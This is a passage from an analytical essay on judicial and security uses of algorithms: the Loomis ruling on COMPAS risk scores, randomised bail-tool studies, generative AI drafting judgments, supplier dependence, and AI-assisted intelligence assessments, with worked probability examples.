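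But the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. A judge whose threshold for detention is a 75 per cent risk needs to know whether a score of eight means a risk of 40 per cent or 80. Very few validation studies report calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match what happened, so she may have a fairly good ranking and still be unable to apply her threshold.

### State v. Loomis

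The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on what a judge may do with a score she can't fully examine. In February 2013, a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun into a house in La Crosse. Police caught him and Eric Loomis soon afterwards. The state charged Loomis with five offences and claimed he had been driving during the shooting, but Loomis said he got into the car only later. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The state dropped the other three, but the plea agreement had them "read in", so the judge could consider them at sentencing.

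The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report also warned that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including on supervision, and the risk assessment. He imposed eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

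Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the court's use of the score had violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the method was secret, that it described a group although he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, and that it took his gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge replied that he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

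The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, and could have challenged any wrong answers. It also thought that a score, considered alongside other factors, could help a judge fit the sentence to the individual. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, but the court held that using gender made the forecasts more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

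The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. They may treat it as one relevant factor in that last decision, in diverting low-risk offenders from prison and in setting the conditions of probation. A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Finally, any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and warn the judge that:

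- the company has refused to disclose how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change
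- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

### What "not determinative" allows

These limits are hard to apply in close cases. Suppose two men with the same record have committed the same offence, and both are on the borderline between probation and prison. One has a risk score of two and the other nine. The judge gives the first man probation and sends the second to prison, citing his record and the seriousness of his offence. Those factors support prison equally for both men, so only the score explains the different sentences, yet the judge has named independent factors as the rule requires.

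A judge who may have broken the rule against using risk scores to decide who goes to prison can say that she was only diverting a low-risk offender, which the court allows. Rewording the rule would not solve the problem, because any factor that a judge may take into account will sometimes change the decision. If it never did, it would have no influence. Requiring independent reasons can prevent a sentence that rests on the score alone, but it can't prevent the score from deciding close cases.

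In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. It is hard to tell which the judge did with the two men. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in her own concurrence, wanted judges to explain on the record how they had weighed the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. That requirement would help more, because a judge who has to discuss a score's weaknesses must at least ask whether any of them applies to the defendant.

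The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without a risk score, but he did not say what he would have done with a low one. If three low scores would have made him reconsider probation, the high scores mattered because they removed a reason to hesitate. If no score could have changed his mind, he had little need for one to corroborate his view. He also gave this account when Loomis was already challenging the sentence, and people are not always good judges of what influenced them. The Supreme Court accepted his account and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

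If that is right, COMPAS did not subordinate Loomis. Rubel and colleagues also find it plausible that he would have received the same sentence without the tool, though they argue that using it still wronged him.

### Whether the warnings help

The Wisconsin Supreme Court hoped that its warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Two of the warnings, that the scoring method is secret and that no Wisconsin validation study exists, give a judge reason to trust every score a little less, but no way to know whether a particular score is too high or too low.

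The warning about race is harder to use than it looks. The court cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS was far more likely to rate black defendants wrongly as high risk than white ones, and more likely to rate white defendants wrongly as low risk. Northpointe disputed this. A conscientious judge might respond by discounting high scores for black defendants. The following invented figures, for two groups of 1,000 people, show why that could be a mistake:

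| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, reoffend | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Rated high risk among those who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk tool generally can't make its ratings equally reliable for both and also give both the same error rates. For example, a high rating may mean a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in either group, even though people in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high risk as those in group B. A judge who discounted high ratings for group A would then make her forecasts worse.

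To use the warning, a judge would need to know whether black and white defendants with high ratings in her court are equally likely to reoffend. The evidence is mixed, since the Supreme Court also cited studies suggesting that COMPAS predicts reoffending better for white offenders. Even a local study might not settle the question if it measured reoffending by arrests, because police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

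The warning about groups applies to every statistical forecast, so it is less useful than an example the court quotes from Wisconsin's corrections department. A young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The score may still be right, because such people may be more likely than others to become violent, but the example could stop a judge from reading the violence bar as a record of past violence.

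The warning that COMPAS was not made for sentencing may be the easiest to use, because a judge can follow it without knowing anything about the algorithm. Sentences also serve to punish and deter, and a judge can't determine from a risk forecast how much punishment a defendant deserves.

A judge's best chance of catching a faulty score is to check the questions and answers behind it. The COMPAS report on Loomis listed twelve previous arrests, and if some of those had belonged to another man, Loomis or his lawyer could have noticed. But because the COMPAS weights are secret, nobody in the courtroom could have said whether the correction would lower a risk score from nine to eight or from nine to four. A judge would have to ask someone to run the assessment again, whereas she could recalculate a PSA score herself.

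### What judges do with scores

The only randomised field trial so far took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the PSA's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a promise to return. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Judges would have made many of the same choices without the PSA, so this figure doesn't measure its influence.

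When judges saw the PSA, they were not significantly more or less likely to release people who went on to reoffend, or to be needlessly strict with people who didn't. This was true for men and women and across racial groups. The trial can't rule out a small effect. If the groups with and without the PSA were equal in size and about 30 per cent of defendants in each had a given outcome, chance could easily produce a difference of four percentage points.

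Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the trial to compare the judges with the PSA itself. They found that always following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more errors than the judges made unaided, particularly more unnecessary cash bail. Judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time and did about as well as those who didn't see it, so they probably did better than if they had always followed it.

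In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) compared sentencing before and after the change. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, they found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence shrank over time. If judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves, we would expect its influence to have grown. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the assessments, and that the judges they surveyed were divided about them. An average could therefore hide some judges who follow almost every recommendation and others who never look at the assessments.

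Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". The tool can't reduce the autonomy of judges who never consult it, but ignoring it unread isn't evidence of careful judgement.

Across many places, risk tools may have reduced imprisonment a little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with risk tools and the odds of reoffending were 15 per cent lower. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a risk tool may also be trying to jail fewer people in other ways. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest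 over-reliance.

That conclusion is reasonable for judges as a group, and it counts against the more alarming predictions about courts. But it doesn't show that judges recognized when the tools were wrong, since a judge who departs from scores at random also avoids relying on them too much.

### When departing is right

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied which bail judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so each judge faced a comparable mix of defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used helped the researchers predict these judges' decisions more accurately, which suggests that they were using such details well. The better judges were less likely to release defendants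 whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult.

The judges who did worse than the algorithm also used extra information. They were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. These defendants resembled the newcomers in the earlier example, but singling them out made the judges' decisions worse. Noticing that a defendant is unusual helps only if the judge knows what the difference implies. The study covered only 62 judges, so its evidence about what separates good overrides from bad ones is suggestive.

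In Virginia, an offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with sentences more lenient than the tool advised. Judges may have made some of these departures while agreeing with the tool about risk. A judge can accept that a twenty-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that his youth makes him less to blame. A judge who reasons this way has kept her moral autonomy. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the tool's advice to divert offenders would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended as often as released ones with the same score. If judges had noticed real dangers that the tool missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

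Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from a tool's advice. In Virginia, judges gave black offenders longer sentences relative to the tool's advice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar problem in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was black. Judges who are free to disagree with a tool can therefore also apply its advice unequally.

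### What a departure costs

Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge must give independent reasons for her sentence whether she follows a risk score or overrides it, so the rule does not make overriding the score more work. But the rule cannot protect her from public blame, and Wisconsin's trial judges face re-election every six years.

Legal scholars cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers doubted risk tools but still preferred to use them because this lowered their own risk. Their doubts had some basis. Cole (2007), in *Umpires Strike Back*, describes how Canadian correctional officials brought tools designed mainly for managing prisoners into bail and sentencing hearings, and how often judges had to rule on whether to admit them. Like the bail judge who feared the newspapers, the survey's respondents had a reason for using a score that had little to do with whether they believed it.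 We can't tell from their stated preference how often it changed a decision.

The American studies suggest that fear of blame is not usually strong enough to make judges follow a tool. Dane County's judges could adopt a tool that was harsher than they were, but they didn't become noticeably harsher. Virginia's judges often departed towards leniency, the direction most likely to bring blame. But none of these studies measured fear directly, and a judge who ignores scores in ordinary cases might still follow one when reporters are in the courtroom.

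### The case against unaided judgement

Even without a risk score, judges often weigh much less than the whole case file. Taking the software away from judges who decide this way would not make them think for themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail judges who said they considered many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

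The best evidence that an algorithm could do better comes from New York City. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained one on data about 758,027 people arrested there between 2008 and 2013. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, reports that they tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In their simulations, letting the algorithm decide whom to release could have cut missed court dates and rearrests by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates or rearrests. Under more cautious assumptions, the reductions were at least 14.4 and 18.5 per cent. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

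Courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem using cases from New York, which assigned them at random to judges who differed in leniency. They used the defendants whom lenient judges had released to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

One study found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, rather than mainly from the riskiest defendants. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes many of the errors to the way judges responded to the current charge. They treated high-risk people as low-risk when the charge was minor, and low-risk people as high-risk when it was serious.

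Even an algorithm trained only to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than they did. It would have followed their general policy without much of their variation from case to case, so part of the problem was that the judges applied their own standards inconsistently. This matters for autonomy as well as accuracy. If a judge would release a man one day and jail him another on the same facts, her reasons don't determine what she does. A score that made her more consistent could give her more control over her decisions.

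This is a good reason to give judges structured advice, but not to have them defer to the scores they now receive. The New York gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides. In Dane County, where judges decided with advice, errors didn't measurably fall. The New York algorithm was also a machine-learning model that Kleinberg and colleagues built from a very large local dataset, while the PSA adds up nine factors and did worse than the Dane County judges.

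Another analysis of the New York data supports a more selective use of algorithms. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that letting an algorithm make the decisions in which those mistakes occurred gave clearly better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing all the judges' decisions gave better results depended on how one weighed jailing people against the harm they might do if released. The case for letting algorithms decide is weaker still in sentencing, where a judge must also consider what the offender deserves.

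A court could address inconsistency by showing a judge her own decisions in similar cases. It could tell her, for example, that she had released forty of the last fifty defendants with similar charges and records, and ask what was different about this one. She could check those files herself, unlike a risk score's forecast, and the standard would be her own. But if she had been jailing people for years because of an out-of-state address, seeing her record would encourage her to continue.

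## Judges, written reasons and generative AI

A risk score gives a judge a number, but she still has to explain her decision herself. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could therefore insist that judges support a sentence with reasons other than the score. Generative AI, which produces text in response to instructions, makes such a rule much easier to satisfy because it can write the reasons too. A judge can use it to summarise a file, research the law or draft a whole judgment, and can then sign reasoning she never worked through.

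AI-drafted judgments make a judge's subordination to the system harder to detect. A judge who defers to a score against the evidence can give only a reason about the system, namely that it is usually right. A drafted judgment gives many reasons about the case, such as the defendant's job, his missed court dates and the statute, and it reads as though somebody had weighed them. An intellectually autonomous judge could explain how her reasons bear on her conclusion, but a judge who has only signed a draft can seem to do the same by reading it aloud. We could tell them apart by asking each of them, without the text, why the losing party lost.

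### From file to signature

Suppose a warehouse worker claims that her employer dismissed her because she complained about the brakes on a forklift truck. The employer says it dismissed her for being late. The file has 600 pages, the judge has one afternoon, and the court provides software that can summarise, research and draft.

The judge begins by asking the software for a summary of the file. The four-page summary correctly reports that the worker was late eleven times, but it omits an email on page 412 in which the worker's manager asked, the day after the complaint, how soon the company could get rid of her. The software had to leave out almost everything, and the lateness takes up far more of the file than the email does. Choosing which facts matter is part of deciding the case, so this is the first point at which the judge is not using her own judgement. She has no reason to suspect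 a problem, since nothing in the summary is false.

At the hearing, the worker, who has no lawyer, says her manager wanted her out. The judge has read nothing that supports this, so she asks one question about it and returns to the timekeeping records. A lawyer would probably have shown the judge the email. Hearings can correct a bad summary, but less reliably for people who represent themselves.

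The judge then asks the software for the relevant law, but she bases her question on the summary, so the software researches the wrong legal problem. It finds three real cases and quotes them accurately, but all three concern employees who complained only that dismissal was too harsh a punishment for lateness. She checks that the cases exist and finds nothing wrong.

If the judge decides first and gives the software her conclusion and reasons, the verdict is hers, although the draft may add reasons she never considered. If she instead asks for a draft to see how the case comes out, she receives a verdict and its justification together, and signs after correcting a date and softening a remark about the worker's honesty.

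She could say in her defence that she read the draft carefully and found it convincing. The software's choice of winner may be some evidence, if it has a good record in such cases, but the quality of the writing adds little. Suppose the software can write a persuasive draft for the right result 95 per cent of the time and for the wrong result 90 per cent of the time. If a judge thought the case evenly balanced, a persuasive draft should raise her confidence in its result from 50 to only about 51 per cent. Checking the draft against the summary wouldn't help, because the software based the draft on that summary.

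Judges have long signed drafts written by their law clerks, so some of this is familiar. But a judge can ask a clerk who has read the file whether anything in it supports the worker, and a good clerk would mention the email without being asked.

### The withdrawn American orders

In 2025, two US federal district judges withdrew inaccurate orders after staff members used generative AI. Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI* reports that law clerks and interns had drafted them, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee rebuked both judges. The committee's chair, Chuck Grassley, called on every American judge to adopt formal measures against the misuse of AI in chambers.

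In Hardwig's account of expertise, a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who examined the evidence. A judge who relies on a clerk may not know that the clerk relied on software, and then it may be that nobody in the chain examined the evidence. These orders carried a judge's name but contained errors, so the name did not guarantee that someone had checked the text against the file.

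The orders came to light because they contained mistakes that outsiders could identify. The forklift judgment has correct dates and cites real cases, so nobody would ask the judge to withdraw it. The number of withdrawn orders is therefore a poor measure of how often judges sign reasoning they haven't gone through. If the software stopped making factual errors, withdrawals would become rarer even if judges read their drafts no more carefully than before.

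### The duty to give reasons

The right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights and EU law requires judges to give reasons for their decisions. A judge doesn't have to answer every argument, but she must address those that could decide the case. Her reasons show the parties that she heard them, help the loser decide whether to appeal, and allow a higher court to review her decision.

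The European standard requires only that a judgment be adequately reasoned, even if the reasoning is incorrect. There is also no general agreement that judges must disclose what actually led them to their decision. A generated draft can therefore meet the standard. When judges had to write their own reasons, a well-reasoned judgment was fairly good evidence that a judge had thought about the case. It is weaker evidence now that software can produce the same text in seconds.

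Generative AI may let judges issue excellent reasons for decisions they have barely considered. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, described the opposite problem when he advised against giving reasons because the judgment would probably be right and the reasons certainly wrong.

The EU's AI Act offers limited help. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. The high-risk category includes software that helps judges interpret facts and law, but it is unclear whether it covers tools such as a search engine for precedents. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who skims a draft and signs it might qualify for this exception, although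 the parties would most want to know about the use of AI by such a judge.

Some legal scholars have therefore considered a stronger duty for judges who use AI. A judge would have to explain how she used it, including:

- which system she used, at what stage and why
- what instructions she gave it and which passages it wrote
- how she checked its output
- whether it changed her view of the case

She would also have to explain how the system works, for example what data its developers trained it on and how reliable it is.

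The technical part of this proposal is hard to defend. Judges are not engineers, and even experts can often explain only approximately how a complex model reached an output. Making the judge explain the system also shifts responsibility to her from the company that built it. Long technical passages could bury the reasons that the parties need, since a page about training data will tell a worker little about why she lost her case.

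Requiring a judge to explain how she used AI is more reasonable, but it also has drawbacks. Documenting every use could take up the time the software saved. In Brazil and Mexico, where the duty to give reasons is already more demanding, parties often appeal solely because they disagree with the reasoning. A judge also may not know whether the software changed her mind. The forklift judge never formed a view of the case without the summary, so she has nothing to compare her decision with.

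She could solve the last problem by writing a few sentences about who should win, and why, before she asks for a draft. This takes minutes and requires no technical knowledge. She would still have missed the email, because she would have written her note after reading the summary. A court could address that by letting each party name, say, ten pages that the judge must read herself.

### What guidance asks of judges

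Courts and international bodies have issued differing guidance to judges on generative AI. Under the guidance for England and Wales, first issued in December 2023, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. They may use AI to help with summaries if they make sure the summaries are accurate. The guidance recommends against using public chatbots for legal analysis, so judges need to know the law well enough to do that analysis themselves.

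Canada's guidelines focus more on the tool, which must be able to give understandable explanations of its output. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice wants judges to indicate whether generative AI contributed to the content or analysis of a text. The guidelines of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, go further. A judge should provide information about how the system operates, how its developers trained it and how far its output informed her decision. She should also identify the passages the system wrote, for instance with quotation marks.

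The forklift judge would go against the English advice if she let a public chatbot analyse the case. She might still meet the Canadian requirement, because the software could produce a fluent explanation of its draft, whether or not the explanation was accurate. Under UNESCO's guidelines, she would have to put almost the entire judgment in quotation marks. The worker would then learn the important fact that software had written most of it, and the embarrassment might persuade the judge to write it herself.

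Disclosure gives limited protection to a judge's autonomy, because a judge who read all 600 pages after seeing the summary could make the same statement about having used AI as one who read none of them. Guidance protects her judgement more directly when it specifies work she must do herself, such as reading certain documents or reaching a decision before asking for a draft.

### Whether AI can "only support" the judge

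Many people accept AI in courts on the condition that it only supports the judge, who makes the final decision. The courts service of England and Wales takes this position. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, predicted as head of civil justice there that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work. If he is right, the condition has to cover very different tasks:

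| Task | What the judge stops doing | How she can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Taking a full note | Ask the people who were there |
| Fetching a case she names | Looking it up | Read the case |
| Summarising the file | Choosing which facts matter | Read the file, which loses the time saved |
| Finding relevant cases | Choosing which legal questions matter | Search again from her own statement of the issue |
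| Drafting the judgment | Working out whether the reasons support the result | Compare it with her own earlier outline |

The judge makes the final decision in every row, so requiring this doesn't distinguish a transcript from a finished draft. The important differences are whether the software makes a choice that could affect the outcome, and whether the judge can check that choice without doing the whole task herself.

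Sharp (2026) draws a similar line between assistance and influence in *Without Fear or Favour*. Dame Victoria Sharp gave this speech in June 2026 as President of the King's Bench Division, one of the most senior judicial posts in England and Wales. She thinks that summarising and translating material may be legitimate uses of AI, provided that courts preserve accuracy, confidentiality and responsibility. She worries less about crude mistakes than about an attractive formulation that subtly narrows the judge's analysis. But a summary can narrow that analysis as much as a draft can, so calling a task summarising or drafting doesn't show whether the AI is assisting the judge or influencing the decision.

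Courts could instead give the software whole tasks that never needed a judge, such as formatting judgments or removing names before publication, and leave the rest to her. She then wouldn't have to supervise work that she can't practically check. Courts would need to choose these tasks carefully, because some look administrative but aren't. Sharp gives the examples of ranking cases by urgency and identifying "low complexity" claims. If software labels the forklift case as a simple dispute about lateness, the worker may get a decision on paper and never have the chance to mention her manager.

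Solicitor News reports that the Master of the Rolls (Vos held this office when he spoke) thinks it is unclear whether machine-led decisions could satisfy the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. If they could not, a signature from a judge who had not considered the case should make little difference.

### Independence from a supplier

English judges won their independence mainly from the Crown. The Act of Settlement of 1701 protected them from dismissal at the monarch's pleasure, and a fourteenth-century oath had already forbidden them to take gifts from the parties. Sharp argues that independence now also requires freedom from "hidden dependencies", which can steer a judge towards an answer before she has thought the case through.

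She calls the larger danger "system capture": courts might come to depend on a few commercial systems that outsiders control and update invisibly. She expects any change to be gradual, with standardised prompts and summaries leading to standardised risk scores and eventually standardised outcomes. The courts would remain formally independent, but they could not inspect, challenge or control the technology that supplied their information.

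Opening up the software would solve only part of this problem. Sharp (2025), in *The Mayflower Lecture 2025*, warned that opaque "black box" processes could undermine core legal values without proper regulation. But a court that could read all of a system's code would still depend on the supplier if it had no alternative when the supplier changed the system or raised the price.

Government can also regain influence through the software it buys. Sharp says that a system the executive buys may reflect the executive's priorities even if nobody acts improperly. In England and Wales, the courts service is an agency of the Ministry of Justice. Suppose a prisoner sues that ministry, and the judge reads a summary of his claim written by software that the ministry chose for its speed. One of the parties has then influenced what the judge reads, even though nobody has told her how to decide.

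Appeals are less likely to correct a judge's errors if the appeal court uses the same AI system as the judge. Suppose the system's summaries omit a decisive document in 2 per cent of cases. If the appeal judges relied on a separate summary that missed such documents equally often but independently, both courts would miss the document in 4 cases out of 10,000. If they used the same system and it repeated the omission, both courts would miss it in 200. Lawyers who pointed out the document would reduce both figures, but some people don't have a lawyer.

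Judges have long relied on commercial publishers for many of their law reports and databases. A publisher prints the same report for everyone, so other lawyers can notice an error in it. But generative AI software writes a new summary for each case file, and perhaps only the judge will see it.

Sharp argues from how the technology works and how courts buy it, and gives no example of a supplier capturing a court. Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence* reports her as saying that AI was the greatest threat, but the speech is more balanced. She says it would be irresponsible not to use AI, given that the Crown Court had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than double the number in 2019. She objects to using it as a substitute for judges, staff, courtrooms and legal aid. The backlog also makes relying on AI summaries riskier, because a judge with too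 many cases has less time to read what a summary left out.

### If the tool decided as well as the judge

Better software could remove many of these worries. It might stop omitting important emails and reach the right result as often as a good judge. Some philosophers think something would still be wrong with letting it decide.

Susienka's argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* concerns judges, doctors and others who owe particular duties to the people they decide about. A man sentenced to life in prison, Susienka argues, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision, and considers it part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect that people are entitled to simply as moral agents. On Susienka's view, software cannot give him this respect because it has no self-consciousness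 and doesn't share human vulnerability, and a judge who merely reports the software's output doesn't give it either.

Susienka considers the reply that a judge could review and sign the software's output. She doubts that judges would often override the software, and thinks the arrangement would weaken their sense of responsibility. Research on risk scores gives some reason to question whether overrides would be rare, since American judges have often departed from the scores. But rejecting a draft is more work than departing from a score, because the judge has to write a new one.

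Her objection holds even if AI is as accurate as a judge, because it doesn't depend on mistakes. But it doesn't rule out every use of an AI draft. A judge can read a draft critically, look at the man in front of her and accept the decision as her own. Writing every word herself doesn't guarantee that she will feel anything, especially at the end of a long day.

If the software were more accurate than judges, leaving decisions to judges would give some people worse decisions so that a judge could bear the weight of making them. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer it. She wants the public to deliberate about which decisions to reserve for humans.

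She also argues that outsourcing degrades the dignity of the person who should have decided. A judge who must apply a harsh law to someone in front of her has reason to ask whether the law is just. A judge who stops making such decisions may lose both the habit of asking and the sense that she is partly responsible for what her society does. This objection would also hold if software were as accurate as judges, since it could apply an unjust law without error.

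Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, are concerned with the social dignity that comes with a judge's office. Judges can lose this dignity, unlike the intrinsic worth that every human being has, which no technology can reduce. It depends partly on their role as people who weigh evidence and give reasons. If a judge becomes an overseer of a machine's output, especially if the machine is opaque, her office loses some of what earned it respect.

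They add that software can't replace what they call collegial pushback. A judge with a hard case may consult a colleague, who urges her to reconsider. She feels some pressure to answer because she regards the colleague as at least her equal, whereas she can ignore a program. This is plausible, but it suggests that software influences judges too little, while the worry about passive overseers is that it influences them too much. Both problems could occur if judges easily accept a draft that agrees with them and dismiss one that doesn't.

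Tamez and Symons consider whether some loss of judicial status would be acceptable in exchange for better outcomes, such as fewer people in prison. They reply mainly that nobody has yet shown benefits large enough to justify it, and that current tools reduce questions about sentencing to questions about risk. This part of their case would be much weaker if the tool decided as well as the judge. They accept that a decline in the dignity of some social roles might be a good thing, and a defendant has little reason to care about a judge's status for its own sake.

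A defendant has reason to care whether the judge explains her decision in terms he can understand and challenge. Tamez and Symons object to opaque systems for this reason and want judges to have tools that explain their outputs. Generative AI can readily produce explanations, so the objection holds only if it matters that the reasons are the judge's own.

It might matter because of the rule of law. The philosopher John Tasioulas has argued for a right to a human decision, and Susienka endorses one for at least some high-stakes cases. Courts exercise power over people who have not agreed to the outcome, and in return those people can put their case to someone who must consider it and answer for the result. This can justify the right without appealing to dignity. If the judge in the forklift case never considered the worker's main argument, the worker has a legitimate complaint even if she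 would have lost anyway.

This objection also holds when accuracy is equal, but it applies equally to judges who work without software. A judge who writes her own judgment and ignores an argument wrongs the worker in the same way. However, her written reasons will probably omit the argument, which gives the worker grounds for an appeal, whereas a generated draft may include a reply to it even though the judge ignored it.

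## Intelligence agencies, police and military targeting

Analysts, police officers and soldiers use software much like that used by judges, but they have fewer ways to find out when it is wrong. A litigant whose argument a judge ignored can usually read the judgment and appeal. Someone assessed by an intelligence agency may never learn of the assessment, and a man an army mistakes for a fighter may die before anyone can object.

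Secrecy makes algorithmic advice harder to check in security agencies. An analyst usually can't show a doubtful output to an outside expert, and the person it concerns can't correct it. Officers often have only hours or seconds to decide, which can put them in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche, where they have to rely on the system because they can't check its output independently. They also seldom learn of their mistakes. If police arrest a man they suspect of planning a bombing, the fact that no bombing follows doesn't show whether they were right.

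Feedback is especially poor when software is used to find something very rare. Suppose that a population of ten million includes 100 people planning attacks, and that a program flags 99 per cent of them along with 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. An officer who investigates a hundred alerts has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no plotters, which is also the most likely result if the program flags people at random.

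No model seems to have successfully predicted terrorist acts by individuals. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, reviewed 131 texts and found no examples of one that had. Attacks are too rare to provide much data, and terrorists have no consistent profile. Agencies have more success with software that translates, searches and sorts material, which an analyst then uses to write an assessment.

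### From a model's output to a minister

British intelligence assessments left out important caveats long before the agencies used AI. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating a professional head of intelligence assessment. Analysts now use standard terms for uncertainty, including those on the "Probability Yardstick", where "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, "likely" 55 to 75 per cent and "unlikely" 25 to 35 per cent.

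*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should report intelligence that comes partly from AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). It describes how analysts condense technical detail before it reaches a minister. A model comes with several error rates and information about its training data. Analysts reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating helps them choose the words in the final assessment.

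In a hypothetical case, a classifier at one of the agencies flags 400 social media accounts as the work of a foreign government, ten days before an election. The engineers have recorded that they tested the classifier only on accounts from a different platform. The agency reduces the result and this caveat to "moderate statistical confidence" and sends that to an analyst in the Joint Intelligence Organisation. She also has a report from a human source that the same government is paying for the accounts. Since the two agree, she writes that the government is "highly likely" to be behind them. An official condenses her paper to one page. The minister reads that intelligence has traced the accounts to a foreign state, and expels two diplomats.

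The engineers' caveat about the platform has been lost along the way, and so has the caveat that the source was not independent. His handler asked him about the accounts because the classifier had flagged them, and he repeated a rumour that the question had started.

We can estimate how much these caveats mattered. Suppose the analyst initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a foreign state ran the accounts. She assumes that the classifier is eight times as likely to flag a state's accounts as anyone else's, and that the source is four times as likely to make his report if it is true as if it is false. On the new platform, however, the classifier is only twice as likely to flag a state's accounts as anyone else's.

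| What the analyst knows | Chance that the state runs the accounts | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neither caveat | 89% | Highly likely |
| The source was not independent | 67% | Likely |
| Both caveats | 33% | Unlikely |

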